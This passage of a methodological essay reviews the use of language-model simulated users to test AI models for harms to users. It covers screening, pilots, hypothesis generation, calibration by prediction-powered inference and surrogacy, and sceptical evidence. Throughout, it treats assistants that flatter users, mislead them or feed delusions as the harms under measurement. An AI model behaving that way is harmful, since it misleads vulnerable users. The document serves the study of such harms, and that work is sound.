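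Circularity also affects which behaviours the team misses. If the simulator shares the assistant's bias towards warmth and certainty, the team is likely to miss harmful behaviours that both models treat as ordinary politeness.

Adding a simulator from another supplier helps only if it makes different mistakes. Suppose the second simulator also misses 30% of harmful behaviours, and the team tests everything that either simulator flags. If the mistakes are independent, the team misses 1.8 harmful behaviours on average instead of six, but gets about 65 false alarms instead of 36. If both simulators miss the same behaviours, the team still misses six. In the opinion surveys, six simulators shared 58% of their error variance, which suggests an outcome somewhere in between.

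Another remedy is to lower the threshold for flagging. The screen with 90% sensitivity requires 40 more human tests than the original and finds four more harmful behaviours. That is ten tests for each additional behaviour, compared with fewer than four for each one the original screen found. Ten tests are too many for a mildly irritating habit but very few for a behaviour that feeds delusions. Anthis and colleagues in effect recommend a low threshold when they put finding interesting possibilities ahead of avoiding false positives.

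The team can also test a random sample of what it rejected. If it tests 30 of the 150 and the human tests make no errors, it has about a 74% chance of finding at least one of the six misses, but on average it will find only 1.2 of them. Such a sample is therefore much better for learning that the screen misses some than for finding most of them.

In a test close to screening for user safety, Ashokkumar and colleagues used GPT-4 to look for social media content likely to lower people's intention to get a COVID vaccine. Bickley takes this as a warning that a model that refuses to write anti-vaccination messages may still help someone choose the most effective one from a set. A safety team would want the same ability so that it could find which of an assistant's messages to worry about first.

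### Pilot studies

Anthis and colleagues describe pilots as preliminary runs that surface possible problems and estimate effect sizes. Simulators are much better suited to finding problems.

Suppose a questionnaire routes people who have never used a chatbot to a question about how often they use one. A simulated participant who takes that route will produce a nonsensical answer, and a researcher who looks into it will find the fault in the questionnaire. A biased simulator can expose this kind of error as well as an unbiased one, and the researcher can confirm it by reading the questionnaire for a minute, without recruiting a human sample. Hullman and colleagues report that researchers have also proposed pretesting attention checks, reverse-worded questions and outcome measures this way.

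A simulated pilot that finds no problems is much less useful than one that does, because it shows only that the study works for language models. Simulated respondents don't tire, so the pilot can miss that a questionnaire is long enough to make real participants give up, though some researchers count this as an advantage because it allows longer questionnaires. A language model may also easily understand a double negative that confuses half of the human sample.

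Effect sizes are harder because a researcher can't check them by looking. The usual measure for planning a study is Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' average answers divided by the standard deviation of the answers. Suppose the simulator gives d = 0.4 for the effect of a flattering assistant on users' confidence in a bad plan, but the true value is 0.2, the twofold inflation that Bickley describes. To have 80% power to detect an effect of 0.4 at the 5% level, the researchers need about 98 people in each group. If the effect is actually 0.2, that study has about 29% power and would need about 392 people in each group to reach 80%.

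So the trial has a 71% chance of finding nothing significant, and somebody may then describe the flattery as harmless. A significant result would also mislead. With 98 people per group, the observed d must be at least 0.28 to count as significant, which is 40% above the true effect. The team would therefore overestimate the effect, and would probably think the simulator was not so far off.

The inflation can arise even if the simulator gets the raw difference right. Hullman and colleagues cite several studies in which simulated answers varied less than human ones. If the assistant raises confidence by 4 points on a scale from 0 to 100, and people's answers have a standard deviation of 20, d is 0.2. The same 4 points give a d of 0.4 if the simulated answers have a standard deviation of 10.

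Small human pilots aren't much use for this purpose either. With 20 people in each group, the 95% interval is about ±0.6, so a true effect of 0.2 can easily come out as 0.7 or −0.3. But adding people reduces this error, whereas adding simulated conversations only narrows the interval around a biased estimate, making it look more accurate than it is.

Researchers can avoid the problem by sizing the trial to detect the smallest effect they care about. If a shift of 0.2 is worth preventing, they need 392 people per group, whatever effect the simulator predicts. Forecasts can still help them decide which trial to run, and Bickley notes that the model's predictions combined with human ones were more accurate than either alone.

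Jessica Hullman's blog post *Validating language models as study participants* suggests a way to use simulation in planning that doesn't depend on accurate prediction. The model acts as a design adversary. The researcher asks it for invented data under different assumptions about the size of the effect and how much people vary, including awkward but plausible cases, and checks whether the planned analysis still works. The model's bias matters little here because nobody treats the invented data as a forecast.

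### Generating hypotheses

Researchers who use a simulator only to generate ideas can tolerate the most error. A wrong hypothesis wastes one human test, or none if someone catches the error first.

The team can still need many human tests. Hullman and colleagues point out that in research aimed at discovery most candidate hypotheses are false, and that true effects in social science are often small, with correlations from about 0.1 (a d of about 0.2) to 0.35. Suppose that one hypothesis in fifty is true, and that the team uses the simulator with 70% sensitivity and 80% specificity. Of 1,000 hypotheses, it will flag 210, of which 14 will be true. The team will therefore need 15 human tests for each real effect, compared with fewer than four for the list of 200 behaviours. Random picking would need 50, so the simulator still helps, but a small bias that lowered the specificity further would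 remove much of that advantage.

Industry teams already use simulated users in this way. *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* (Zhu, Hou and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve studies for companies and other partners. In one, simulated visitors tried out a professional networking site. About 98% reached the signup entrance, but about 1% said they would register. They rated the site as clear, and their explanations mentioned identity checks and document storage. These explanations suggest a hypothesis to test with people, that clearer privacy terms will bring in more users than easier navigation. The company shouldn't base business plans on the 1% figure.

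Another of the twelve concerns an assistant for drivers. Zhu and colleagues made two versions of each of 50 simulated drivers, one who volunteers preferences and one who gives them only when asked. When the task was to cancel a stop on the route, the assistant satisfied preferences 18 to 44 percentage points more often for the drivers who volunteered them. This held whether GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 or Gemini 3.7 Flash simulated the drivers. It suggests that an assistant should ask more questions, and that users who don't volunteer their preferences may be getting worse service.

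Agreement among three current models is encouraging, but less so than agreement among three independent sources would be. The models agreed on the direction of selected effects but not on their size, and they differed in a task about a breakfast stop. Simulated clients also reversed their ranking of two contract revisions when the prompt left out the personas, although the prompt differed in other ways too.

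Tests with people can correct a wrong hypothesis, but a hypothesis that no simulator suggests never gets tested. Hullman and colleagues describe this risk using Messeri and Crockett's phrase "illusion of exploratory breadth", in which scientists believe they are searching the whole space of hypotheses while they search a narrower one. Real users might ask an assistant the same question for the fifth time at three in the morning, lie about their age, or paste its advice into a message to an ex-partner. A simulated user with an assistant's good manners may do none of these things unless someone thinks to ask for them, and a researcher who has read ten thousand polite simulated conversations may believe they have seen the full range of user behavior.

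Measuring this narrowing is difficult. Maiorano (2026), in *Proxy-Validated LLM UX Micro-Simulations*, had models play users of a software product and name what annoyed them, then compared the mix of complaints with the mix in real app reviews and support messages. On a scale from 0 (nothing in common) to 1 (identical), the score against reviews of Gojek, an Indonesian app, was 0.128. A low score can come from complaints the models missed or from ones they invented. Maiorano also treats the reviews only as a rough proxy and found the score unstable when recalculated on resampled data, so it illustrates the concern but doesn't reliably measure the narrowing.

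The favourable evidence also has a gap that Anthis and colleagues point out: Hewitt's team did not report how well the simulations did on effects that people found hard to predict, which is where discoveries would be made. A simulator can be as accurate as experts overall by predicting what they predict. Such a simulator is good enough for sorting a list that someone else has drawn up, but as a source of hypotheses it would mostly return what the researchers already believed.

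None of these studies uses simulated users to generate a hypothesis about user safety and then tests it with people. Zhu and colleagues stop before the human test and present their results as directions for one. The vaccination analysis drew on experiments that researchers had already run on people. Safety researchers would learn more from a few studies that complete both steps, including ones where the hypothesis fails, than from another replication of old experiments. Hullman and colleagues propose that laboratories routinely publish how they used simulation for discovery alongside the final human results. Over time, this would show how far to trust a simulated ranking in each field.

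In safety research the human study may also be impossible. Nobody should expose people with delusions to the ten behaviours rated most harmful in simulation, even if researchers promised to check the result on people. Sometimes researchers can test the remedy instead of the harm, for example by giving half of an assistant's existing users a version without the suspect behaviour. Where they can't do that either, they have a hypothesis they can't test, and they will be somewhat tempted to publish it as a finding. Josef Brüderl of LMU Munich, quoted in taz, fears that if this becomes common, simulated results will go into the data that produce the next simulated results. A later simulator might then reproduce the original error, and researchers could mistake that for confirmation.

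## The case for calibration: correcting simulated results with a human sample

Calibration uses human evidence in the estimate itself, whereas screening leaves it to a later study. A team runs its simulated conversations, recruits a modest number of people for the same scenarios, measures how far the simulated results differ from the human ones, and uses that difference to adjust the simulated result. Advocates hold that this makes even the most demanding claims possible, about levels as well as contrasts, including in confirmatory research.

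An accurate simulator can still bias a study's results, because even small errors can correlate with what is being studied. Hullman and colleagues cite a demonstration by Egami and others in which a model labelled 90% of cases correctly. A regression that treated those labels as human labels was off by roughly 30%, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40% of the time.

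### A simulated average plus a correction

The best-known method is prediction-powered inference. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, developed it for fields such as protein science, where a model predicts cheaply what a laboratory measures slowly. It needs a large sample with predictions only, and a small calibration sample with both a prediction and the true outcome for every case. For an average, the estimate is:

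simulated average in the large sample + average of (human − simulated) in the calibration sample

Suppose a team finds that an assistant misleads 45% of 10,000 simulated users. The team also recruits 400 people and gives each one a simulated counterpart with the same traits and scenario. The assistant misleads 28% of the people and 44% of their counterparts, a difference of 16 points. Subtracting this from the original 45% gives a corrected estimate of 29%.

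The correction does not depend on why the simulator is wrong. The simulator may be too agreeable, share the assistant's bias toward a confident tone, or be the same model as the assistant. As long as the human outcomes really come from people, the 16 points include all the resulting error. This answers circularity more directly than the case for comparing systems does, because it does not require assuming that the bias is small or equal on both sides.

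The correction does cost precision. With 400 people and no simulator, the standard error of the 28% is 2.2 points. For the corrected estimate it is

√[Var(human − simulated)/n + Var(simulated)/N]

where n is 400 and N is 10,000. Suppose the paired outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, which means roughly these counts:

| | Misled the simulated counterpart | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| Misled the person | 94 | 18 |
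| Did not | 82 | 206 |

The standard error then comes to 2.4 points, so using the 10,000 simulated conversations gives the team a less precise estimate than the human sample alone. Person and counterpart disagree in 100 of the 400 pairs, which makes the differences vary more than the human outcomes do. At these rates, the correlation has to exceed about 0.58 for the plain estimate to be more precise than the human sample alone.

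### Weighting the simulator by its usefulness

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, repair this with a weight, λ:

human average + λ × (simulated average in the large sample − simulated average in the calibration sample)

A weight of 1 gives the plain estimate back, and a weight of 0 ignores the simulator. The best weight for an average is

λ = Cov(human, simulated) / [(1 + n/N) × Var(simulated)]

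which is 0.43 here. The two simulated averages differ by one point, so the tuned estimate is 28.4%.

| Estimate | Misled | Standard error | Human participants needed to match it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator alone | 45% | 0.5 points | none would match it, as it is biased |
| Humans alone | 28% | 2.2 points | 400 |
| Plain correction | 29% | 2.4 points | 343 |
| Tuned correction | 28.4% | 2.0 points | 527 |

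With the best weight, the variance is that of the human sample multiplied by 1 − ρ²/(1 + n/N), where ρ is the paired correlation. Unlimited simulated conversations would raise the effective sample size only from 527 to 533. A correlation of 0.3 would give 438, and one of 0.7 would give 756. The human sample removes the bias however bad the simulator is, and the simulator can add precision only through its correlation with people. If that correlation is zero, the best weight is also zero and the team has an ordinary human study.

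This correlation is different from the 0.85 that Hewitt's team found between simulated and real effects, which compares average effects across experiments. Calibration requires the simulator to predict which people the assistant will mislead, and in which scenarios. A model can forecast averages well but still be poor at predicting which of two users will be misled by a claim.

So far the correlations that matter look low. *The Mixed Subjects Design* (Broska, Howes and van Loon, 2025) brought the method to social science, treating people as the gold standard and model predictions as potentially informative extra observations. Hullman and colleagues report that the study added 100,000 predicted decisions to 10,000 human decisions in moral dilemmas, and that the combined data were worth at most 11,275 human decisions. They also report gains of up to 14% from *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited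 Human Data* (2025), which used 100 human responses in each of two large surveys. By the formula above, both gains correspond to a correlation of about 0.35, which would make the 400 people in the example worth about 453.

Better models may raise that, but only up to a limit. People give different answers to the same question on different days, and no simulator can predict the part of a reaction that the person wouldn't repeat.

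Whether the gain is worth paying for depends on prices. *Introduction to Mixed-Subjects Designs with the mixedsubjects Package* (van Loon and Kanopka, 2026) uses $5 for a human response and one cent for a prediction. At those prices, the 127 extra participants in the example would cost $635, and the 10,400 simulated conversations would cost $104. But a ten-round conversation with capable models on both sides could easily cost ten cents, which would bring the simulation to $1,040, more than the extra participants would cost. At that price, running 2,000 conversations in the large sample instead of 10,000 would cost $240 in all and still match 505 participants. The method saves the most money when participants are expensive, such as doctors or lawyers.

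Hullman and colleagues ask whether researchers who have enough human data to estimate the bias might do just as well using the human data alone. For rare harms, researchers may not have enough human data to do either. If an assistant seriously harms 0.5% of users, a sample of 400 will contain two such cases on average, which is too few for a reliable correction.

### Calibrating a comparison

To compare two assistants, the team randomly assigns people to one or the other and uses each group's responses to correct the simulated level for that assistant. Because this estimates the bias specific to each assistant, it also removes that bias, which subtracting one simulated level from the other would leave in place. The guide by van Loon and Kanopka allows a separate weight for each assistant, which helps when the simulator predicts reactions to one better than to the other.

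The advantage of simulation here is that a simulated user can talk to assistant A and then to assistant B with no memory of A, which a person can't do. The difference between the same simulated user's two outcomes usually varies less than the difference between two strangers' outcomes, so it gives a more precise estimate. In the guide's budget example, $5,000 pays for either 1,000 people, with a standard error of 0.060, or 970 people and 7,500 simulated ones, with a standard error of 0.043. Matching the lower error with people alone would take nearly twice as many people. But the example uses invented data in which each prediction is a scaled copy of the true answer plus noise. The resulting correlations, about 0.64 and 0.77, are well above the 0.35 in the studies of real behaviour.

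Calibration is unbiased in the sense that it is right on average over many studies, but the estimate from any one study can still be far from the true effect. In the same invented data, the true effect is 0.30, the human sample alone gives 0.50, and the guide's most flexible mixed estimate gives 0.18. Both 95% intervals contain the true effect, but neither estimate is close to it.

The guarantee also has conditions. The people in the calibration sample must come from the same population as the simulated cases, or the team must reweight them to match. The simulator must do the same job in both samples. If it predicts the person's final belief from real transcripts in the 400 pairs, but writes the user's side itself in the 10,000, the correction is based on the error of a different procedure. The team must also not have trained the simulator on the calibration data, since it would then look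 more accurate on those cases than on the rest. *Cross-Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) describes a variant that lets a team use its few human cases for both training and calibration, with more precise results than setting some of them aside for training.

### Carrying a calibration over to a new system

The methods so far all require people who have used the system under test. A company that ships a new assistant every few weeks would rather calibrate its simulator once, on old systems, and test the new ones in simulation. Persson and colleagues at Spotify set out the conditions that must hold for this to work. They treat the simulated outcome as a surrogate, an idea from medical statistics, where a trial may measure blood pressure in place of strokes because strokes take years to appear.

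Let W be the system (0 for the old one, 1 for the new), X the user's traits, Y the human outcome and Y* the simulated one. P is 0 for the data that include people and 1 for the data that are only simulated. From the human data the team learns a calibration function:

μ(x, y*) = E[Y | X = x, Y* = y*, P = 0]

This is the average human outcome among people with traits x whose simulated counterparts had outcome y*. In the example, if we ignore traits, the assistant misled 53% of the people whose counterparts it misled (94 of 176) and 8% of the people whose counterparts it did not mislead (18 of 224).

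Two assumptions let the team apply those percentages to a new system.

- Surrogacy, Y ⊥ W | X, Y*: given a person's traits and the simulated outcome, knowing which system the person used adds nothing to a prediction of the human outcome. For an average effect, it is enough that the mean of Y doesn't depend on the system.
- Comparability, Y ⊥ P | X, Y*: the relation between simulated and human outcomes is the same in the calibration data as in the data that are only simulated. The traits and simulated outcomes in the simulated data must also occur in the calibration data.

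If both hold, the effect of switching from the old system to the new one on people is

τ = E[μ(X, Y*) | P = 1, W = 1] − E[μ(X, Y*) | P = 1, W = 0]

The proof starts with people who share the same traits. Their average outcome under a system is the average human outcome at each value of Y*, weighted by how often that value occurs under that system. Surrogacy makes the average human outcome at each value the same for both systems, so we can use μ for both. Comparability lets us take μ from the older data. Averaging over traits then gives each system's level.

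Suppose the new assistant misleads 60% of simulated users. The calibrated figure is 0.60 × 53% + 0.40 × 8%, or about 35%, against 28% for the old one. Calibration reduces the difference between the two assistants from 15 points to 7. Together, these assumptions are weaker than full interchangeability because the simulator doesn't have to match people in absolute terms. They do require the simulator to stay fixed, so changing the model, prompt or sampling temperature means learning μ again.

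### How the assumptions fail in tests of AI systems

Surrogacy fails when a new system influences people in a way the simulator doesn't detect. Suppose the new assistant speaks in a warm voice, but the simulator reads only the transcript. The new assistant misleads 45% of simulated users, just as the old one did, so the calibrated difference is zero. But where the simulated user stays unconvinced, the voice persuades some of the real people, and the assistant misleads 20% of them instead of 8%. The true rate is then 35%, and the procedure misses the whole seven-point increase. Memory of earlier chats could have the same effect, as could a relationship that builds up over months, or a style of argument that the simulator has learned from the same training not to respond to.

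Comparability fails when the people or the setting change. A team that applied a calibration from quiz questions to medical advice would have this problem even if the assistant stayed the same. In the opinion surveys, the country-level correction worked across countries but made the results worse when it came from unrelated questions.

Persson and colleagues offer a test that can refute surrogacy but not confirm it. They learn μ on one part of the human data, predict the outcomes in the rest, and check for each system whether the average of Y − μ(X, Y*) differs from zero. With 200 people on the speaking assistant, that average would be about 6.6 points and its standard error 3.2, so the test would detect the problem a little over half the time. The test also requires people who have used the new assistant, because a check on past systems alone can pass even when the new one violates the assumption.

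The paper demonstrates this with artificial data, learning a calibration from two old treatments and applying it to a third with an effect that bypasses the surrogate. The estimate for the third treatment is off by 0.14 on a true effect of 0.72. This failure is less striking because the calibrated estimate for the old treatments was also off, by 0.12 on a true effect of 0.30.

For missing overlap, Persson and colleagues derive a worst-case bound. If outcomes never exceed B in size, the mismatch between the two datasets can change the calibrated effect by at most

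2B × (TV₀ + TV₁)

where TV, the total variation distance, is the share of each system's distribution of traits and simulated outcomes that the two datasets do not have in common. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. The bound is safe but very loose. To guarantee an error below five points on a yes-or-no outcome, the datasets would have to match on all but about 1.25% for each system. It also takes μ as given, so it offers no protection if the relation between simulated and human outcomes has itself changed.

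### Averaging repeated draws

Language models answer at random to some degree, and the same simulated user may accept a claim in one run and reject it in the next. Persson and colleagues show that calibrating on a single run shrinks the estimated effect. In a linear model, the estimate recovers only the fraction

R = Var(signal) / [Var(signal) + Var(noise)/K]

where the signal is the simulator's average response for a given user and system, its variance is what remains after accounting for traits, and K is the number of runs per user. If signal and noise vary equally, one run recovers half of the effect and ten runs recover 91%. Persson and colleagues expect five to ten runs to help substantially, although in a deliberately noisy test they needed 200 to get from 0.02 to 0.28 on a true effect of 0.30.

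Averaging many runs also improves prediction-powered inference, even when the simulator is perfectly realistic. Suppose its reactions follow exactly the same distribution as those of people with the same traits in the same scenario, and that traits and scenario explain a quarter of the variance in human outcomes. A single run then correlates with the person's outcome at only 0.25, because the simulator's random variation is unrelated to the person's. The average of many runs correlates at 0.5. In the example with 400 people, using a single run makes the estimate as precise as one from 426 participants, while using the average makes it as precise as one from 527.

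### The headline experiments

Persson and colleagues tested this approach on the Upworthy archive, where visitors to a news site saw one of several headlines for the same story. They took 417 experiments in which one headline contained a question and the other did not, and had GPT-4o mini predict each headline's click rate ten times. Among real visitors, question headlines lowered the click rate by 0.116 percentage points.

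| Estimate | Effect, in percentage points | Share of the human effect | Gap from the human effect, in standard errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real visitors | −0.116 | 100% | – |
| Raw predictions | −0.045 | 39% | 2.7 |
| Linear calibration | −0.056 | 48% | 2.3 |
| Random forest | −0.079 | 68% | 1.2 |
| Boosted trees | −0.072 | 62% | 1.4 |

Random forests and boosted trees can learn a curved relation between predicted and real clicks. According to the abstract, they close the gap, but this is true only in the sense that the remaining gap could be due to chance. For the random forest, the gap's 95% interval runs from slightly below zero to more than four fifths of the human effect. The result would probably be inconclusive under an equivalence test like the one Zerhoudi used.

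The checks gave mixed results. When Persson and colleagues learned the calibration on the earlier experiments and tested it on the later ones, the surrogacy test rejected the linear version but not the two flexible ones. The two periods' distributions overlapped by only about 18%, and the worst-case bound was 3.30, which ruled out nothing because click rates lie between 0 and 1 and so no two effects can differ by more than 2. The largest actual error in that comparison was only about 0.013 percentage points, partly because the general shift in click rates over time affected both kinds of headline alike. The model also showed little sign of having memorised the headlines when asked to complete them from their first four words.

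This was a fairly easy case for calibration. The headlines in each test were new, but the experiments used for calibration had already included other question headlines. An assistant with a new way of influencing people is more like a headline format that Upworthy had never tried.

### New systems and the price of fresh human cases

Persson and colleagues reach a similar conclusion about their own method. They argue that an experiment on a language model, unlike one on people, is right only by assumption rather than by design. Past data can refute the assumptions but can't establish them for a truly new treatment, so they are hardest to justify where simulation would save the most. Yang's preprint *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) makes an unusually strong case for substituting models for people, but even it excludes novel paradigms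 and safety-critical applications.

Advocates of calibration can reply that a pilot with a modest number of people who use the new system will restore validity. Persson and colleagues suggest adding the average error measured in the pilot to the calibrated estimate, which is prediction-powered inference again with a better predictor. With 200 people on the speaking assistant, the correction would on average bring the 28% up to the true 35%, whether or not anyone had thought of the voice as a channel. But every new system would need its own 200 people. The old calibration does little to reduce that number, because the corrected estimate is only as precise as one from about 220 people with no simulator.

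To decide how many people to recruit, Persson and colleagues add the cost of the pilot to the expected cost of a wrong decision and choose the sample size that minimizes the total. If releasing the wrong assistant would cost $100,000 and each participant costs $5, a 400-person pilot costs $2,000 and is worth running if it lowers the chance of that mistake by more than two percentage points. They accept skipping the pilot for low-stakes changes that pass every check. For novel, high-stakes changes, they would rely almost entirely on human testing and use the simulator as a source of ideas.

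Most tests of sycophancy or over-reliance could include a human calibration sample, since an hour with a flattering assistant does an adult volunteer little harm. The ethical reasons that rule out a human follow-up to screening also rule out such a sample for the *EmoAgent* tests.

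## The sceptical case: agreement with past human data does not carry over

Persson and colleagues would use a simulator calibrated on old systems to evaluate a new one when little is at stake. Sceptics would not, because they doubt that past agreement with people is strong evidence about the next case. They ask how the agreement came about. The simulator may have reached people's answers by a different route, or researchers may have adjusted it until it matched. It may have copied what people say but not how they react to a treatment, or memorised a published result. Or it may have faced a test it could hardly fail.

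### The same answers by a different route

Dillion and colleagues reported in 2023 that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated with human ratings at 0.95. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025), Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues suspect that the model matched human ratings so closely because such sentences are common in its training text. They argue that language models generalise to sentences with similar wording, while people generalise to situations with similar meaning. To test this, they changed a few words, sometimes a single letter, in 30 of the scenarios so that each looked almost the same but meant something different. For example, they changed cutting off an elder's beard "to shame him" to cutting it off "to shave him".

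In the final sample, 374 Americans each rated either the original or the reworded scenarios from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both sets: GPT-3.5, a small version of GPT-4, Llama 3.1 70B, and Centaur, a version of Llama fine-tuned on about ten million human responses from 160 experiments. The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original wording, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the new wording.

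| What person X did | People | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Took a shortcut on the marathon course in order to win | −2.51 | −3.80 |
| Ran on the marathon course in order to win | 1.22 | −3.90 |
| Campaigned to release wrongfully convicted prisoners | 2.60 | 3.86 |
| Campaigned to release rightfully convicted prisoners | −1.35 | 3.81 |

Rewording moved people's ratings by 2.20 points on average, Centaur's by 1.25 and GPT-4's by 0.42. Noise in the human averages can't explain the gap, since their standard errors are only about 0.16 points. Some of the new scenarios are very odd (one involves closing a lift door on an elderly mosquito), and today's models may well respond to changes that the four tested here missed. But the failure would matter a great deal in a test of over-reliance, because "you need to check this" and "you needn't check this" are worded almost alike, and a simulator that responds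 to both in the same way can't distinguish a careful assistant from a careless one.

Schröder and colleagues also cite a proof by van Rooij and others that no feasible procedure can learn, from observations alone, to respond as humans do to every possible input, so every simulator fails somewhere. But the proof doesn't show where the failures are, and a simulator could still work for every conversation a safety team would want to run.

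The psychologist Zhicheng Lin makes a broader case in *Six Fallacies in Substituting Large Language Models for Human Participants*, which separates functional equivalence (the same outputs) from mechanistic equivalence (the same processes). The six fallacies are:

- equating next-word prediction with human intelligence;
- taking the model for an average human, although developers tune it to be more accurate and helpful than one;
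- treating agreement with people as an explanation of how people think;
- anthropomorphising the model;
- essentialising identities, as if a demographic label settled what someone believes;
- substituting model data for human evidence.

Lin offers safeguards for each, mainly checking the model's outputs against human data before relying on them. In an earlier version of the argument, *Large language models as linguistic simulators and cognitive models in human research* (2024), Lin also advises researchers to treat a model as a tool that can play many roles and whose behaviour depends on its training, never as a sample of people. Lin expects engineering to remove some limitations but not those that come from learning about life only through text. One of Lin's examples is people blind from birth, who can infer a good deal about how animals look but answer differently from sighted people, particularly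 about colour.

That example also supports the reply that much can be inferred from language, and that one can often guess where such inference will fail. Functional equivalence would be enough to estimate the share of users whom an assistant misleads, because that share depends only on outputs. GPT-4 forecast the effects of unpublished experiments, though no one had shown that it reasons as people do. Bickley cautions that predicting human responses is different from understanding them, but a safety team may need only the prediction.

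The two sides disagree about untested cases. If humans and simulated people reached their answers by a shared process, that would be a reason to expect agreement there. Without one, researchers have only the past record. They can partly test whether the process is shared. *Reason-Mediated Behavioral Models for Auditing LLM Social Simulators* (2026) describes sorting stated reasons, such as price or trust in a product's safety, into categories, then checking whether human and simulated reasons support the same prediction of behaviour. Researchers can also alter or remove a reason and see whether the prediction changes sensibly. Stated reasons don't establish what caused a choice, so the method can expose a bad simulator but can't certify a good one. A language model can also write a convincing human reason for almost any answer, and in another blog post Jessica Hullman is wary of researchers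 who ask simulated participants to explain themselves and offer the answers as evidence that a replication is sound.

### Adjusting the simulator until it agrees

Anyone who simulates people has to choose a model, decide what to tell it about each person, and set its temperature, which controls how random its answers are. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) tested how much such choices matter. The human data were 85 people's answers to two questionnaires, one on whether people get what they deserve and one on gut feelings towards Black and white Americans. Cummins simulated the same people in 252 ways, combining nine models, run at different temperatures or reasoning efforts, with three amounts of demographic detail and three ways of presenting the questions.

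The two questionnaires correlated at 0.26 among real people, but among simulated people the correlation ranged from −0.26 to 0.71, depending on the configuration. GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 came closest, at 0.24, but its correlation fell to −0.18 at a temperature of 1.5 and to 0.00 at 0.5. No configuration was best at everything, and those that reproduced the spread of answers well on one questionnaire were not reliably better on the other.

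Chance produces some of this range. If the roughly 230 configurations that gave usable results all had a true correlation of 0.21, the average Cummins found, their measured correlations would still range from about −0.1 to 0.5 with samples of 85. The observed range is considerably wider, so the choices seem to matter, although the effect of any single change in temperature is uncertain.

A published match between simulated and human data is therefore hard to interpret unless the researchers disclose how many configurations they tried. If each one has a 10% chance of matching by luck, a team that tries 20 independent ones has an 88% chance of finding at least one match. A team can do this without intending to deceive anyone, by rewriting the prompt until the simulated users "behave properly" and stopping when the results look right. A company testing its own assistant may think the results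 look right when few simulated users come to harm.

Defenders can point to that average of 0.21, which is close to the human 0.26. Cummins recommends that researchers run many reasonable configurations and report them all in a specification curve, a chart of the result under each one. Crainic, Yee and Koh, in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice*, extend the method to prompts and calculate how much of the variation each choice explains. Researchers can also preregister a configuration. These remedies address selective reporting, but they do not remove a shared bias. In Zerhoudi's surveys, averaging six simulators left their shared error in place. The close average of 0.21 may also be luck, since it is for one correlation in one small sample.

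### Realistic answers, wrong effects

The case for comparing systems depends on simulators getting differences right even when they misjudge levels. Li and Ji (2026), in *When simulations look right but causal effects go wrong*, found something close to the reverse. They used an experiment in which 59,508 people in 62 countries saw one of 11 messages or exercises about climate change, or none. The experiment measured belief in climate change, support for climate policies, and action, which was how much of a task people completed to have trees planted. Three small models (GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite and Claude 3 Haiku) received each person's profile and predicted their answers.

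Averaged over countries, simulated belief was within a point of human belief on a 100-point scale, but the estimated effects of the messages, averaged over the three outcomes, were off by about nine points. Some of that error is noise in the human figures, since a typical country had about 80 people per message. But a linear regression trained on human data was off by only 4.3 points when compared with the same noisy figures. The models were hardly better at predicting effects in countries where they predicted individuals' answers well. The two kinds of error correlated at 0.22 for belief and −0.08 for action.

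Attempts to make the simulated people more realistic sometimes increased the error. When Li and Ji showed the models answers from six similar respondents, the models ordered countries more accurately, but Claude's error for effects on action rose from 8.4 to 44.2 points. Prompting the models to reason from values to beliefs to behaviour reduced the overall error by more than a third but barely reduced the error for action. In GPT's simulations, this prompt also raised the correlation between belief and action to 0.75. The correlation among real people was 0.11, since many who worry about the climate do little about it. Similarly, a simulated user who says an assistant is trustworthy may be far more likely to act on its advice than a real user who says the same.

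Li and Ji studied only climate messages and lightweight models, but simulations also get effects wrong on other topics and with other models. In *Validated Behavioral Hypotheses as a Lens for Evaluating Participant Simulation* (2026), half of the simulated results showed no effect or a reversed one where the human study had found an effect. Excluding human effects near zero, 54% of simulated effects were less than half or more than twice the published size.

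*Bias Cascade* (Zheng, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-6 Luna, on 30 tasks drawn from classic social science studies. In one version, a model reads a description of the study and predicts the direction of the effect. In the other, the model plays the participants, often over many rounds, under two conditions that differ in one respect. Zheng and colleagues then calculate the effect from the simulated participants' behaviour. The score is the share of results in the right direction minus the share in the wrong direction.

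| | Right direction | No effect | Wrong direction | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best model (GLM-5.3), predicting | 92% | 1% | 7% | 0.847 |
| Best model (GLM-5.3), simulating | 66% | 13% | 21% | 0.453 |
| Weakest model (Qwen3.6-35B-A3B), simulating | 49% | 15% | 35% | 0.140 |

All eight models did better at predicting than at simulating. Zheng and colleagues illustrate how a model can reproduce people's beliefs about a situation and still get the effect of a change wrong. Suppose a rule change raises the share of people who think cooperation is in their interest from a quarter to three quarters. Simulated participants hold the same beliefs in the same proportions, but they cooperate whatever they believe, because their training has made them obliging. The human cooperation rate rises by 50 points, while the simulated rate stays at 100%, so the simulation shows no effect.

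Interaction can reverse an effect. In another of their constructed examples, one player learns what the other has just done. A human player copies that action, while a simulated one does the opposite. Each player still chooses each action half of the time, so checking the two players separately would reveal nothing wrong. But the information helps people coordinate and prevents simulated players from coordinating at all.

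Zheng and colleagues call the build-up of such errors a bias cascade. As they expected, simulations did worse on tasks with more steps between the change and the outcome. A long conversation with an assistant also has many steps, so a simulated user could drift away from a real one. This is a conjecture, because the benchmark contains no such conversations. On its six tasks in social psychology and group behaviour, the models did about as well at simulation as at prediction. Paraphrasing the instruction that told GLM-5.3 to play a role also changed its score, from 0.453 to as low as 0.220 or as high as 0.593.

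The natural reply is to validate simulators directly on effects rather than on realism. Li and Ji recommend this, and Ashokkumar's team did it and found a high correlation between simulated and human effects. The objection to realism doesn't apply to that evidence. But the evidence doesn't show whether the correlation holds for effects that build up over a conversation, or how much of it is due to the studies being in the models' training data.

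### Results the model has read before

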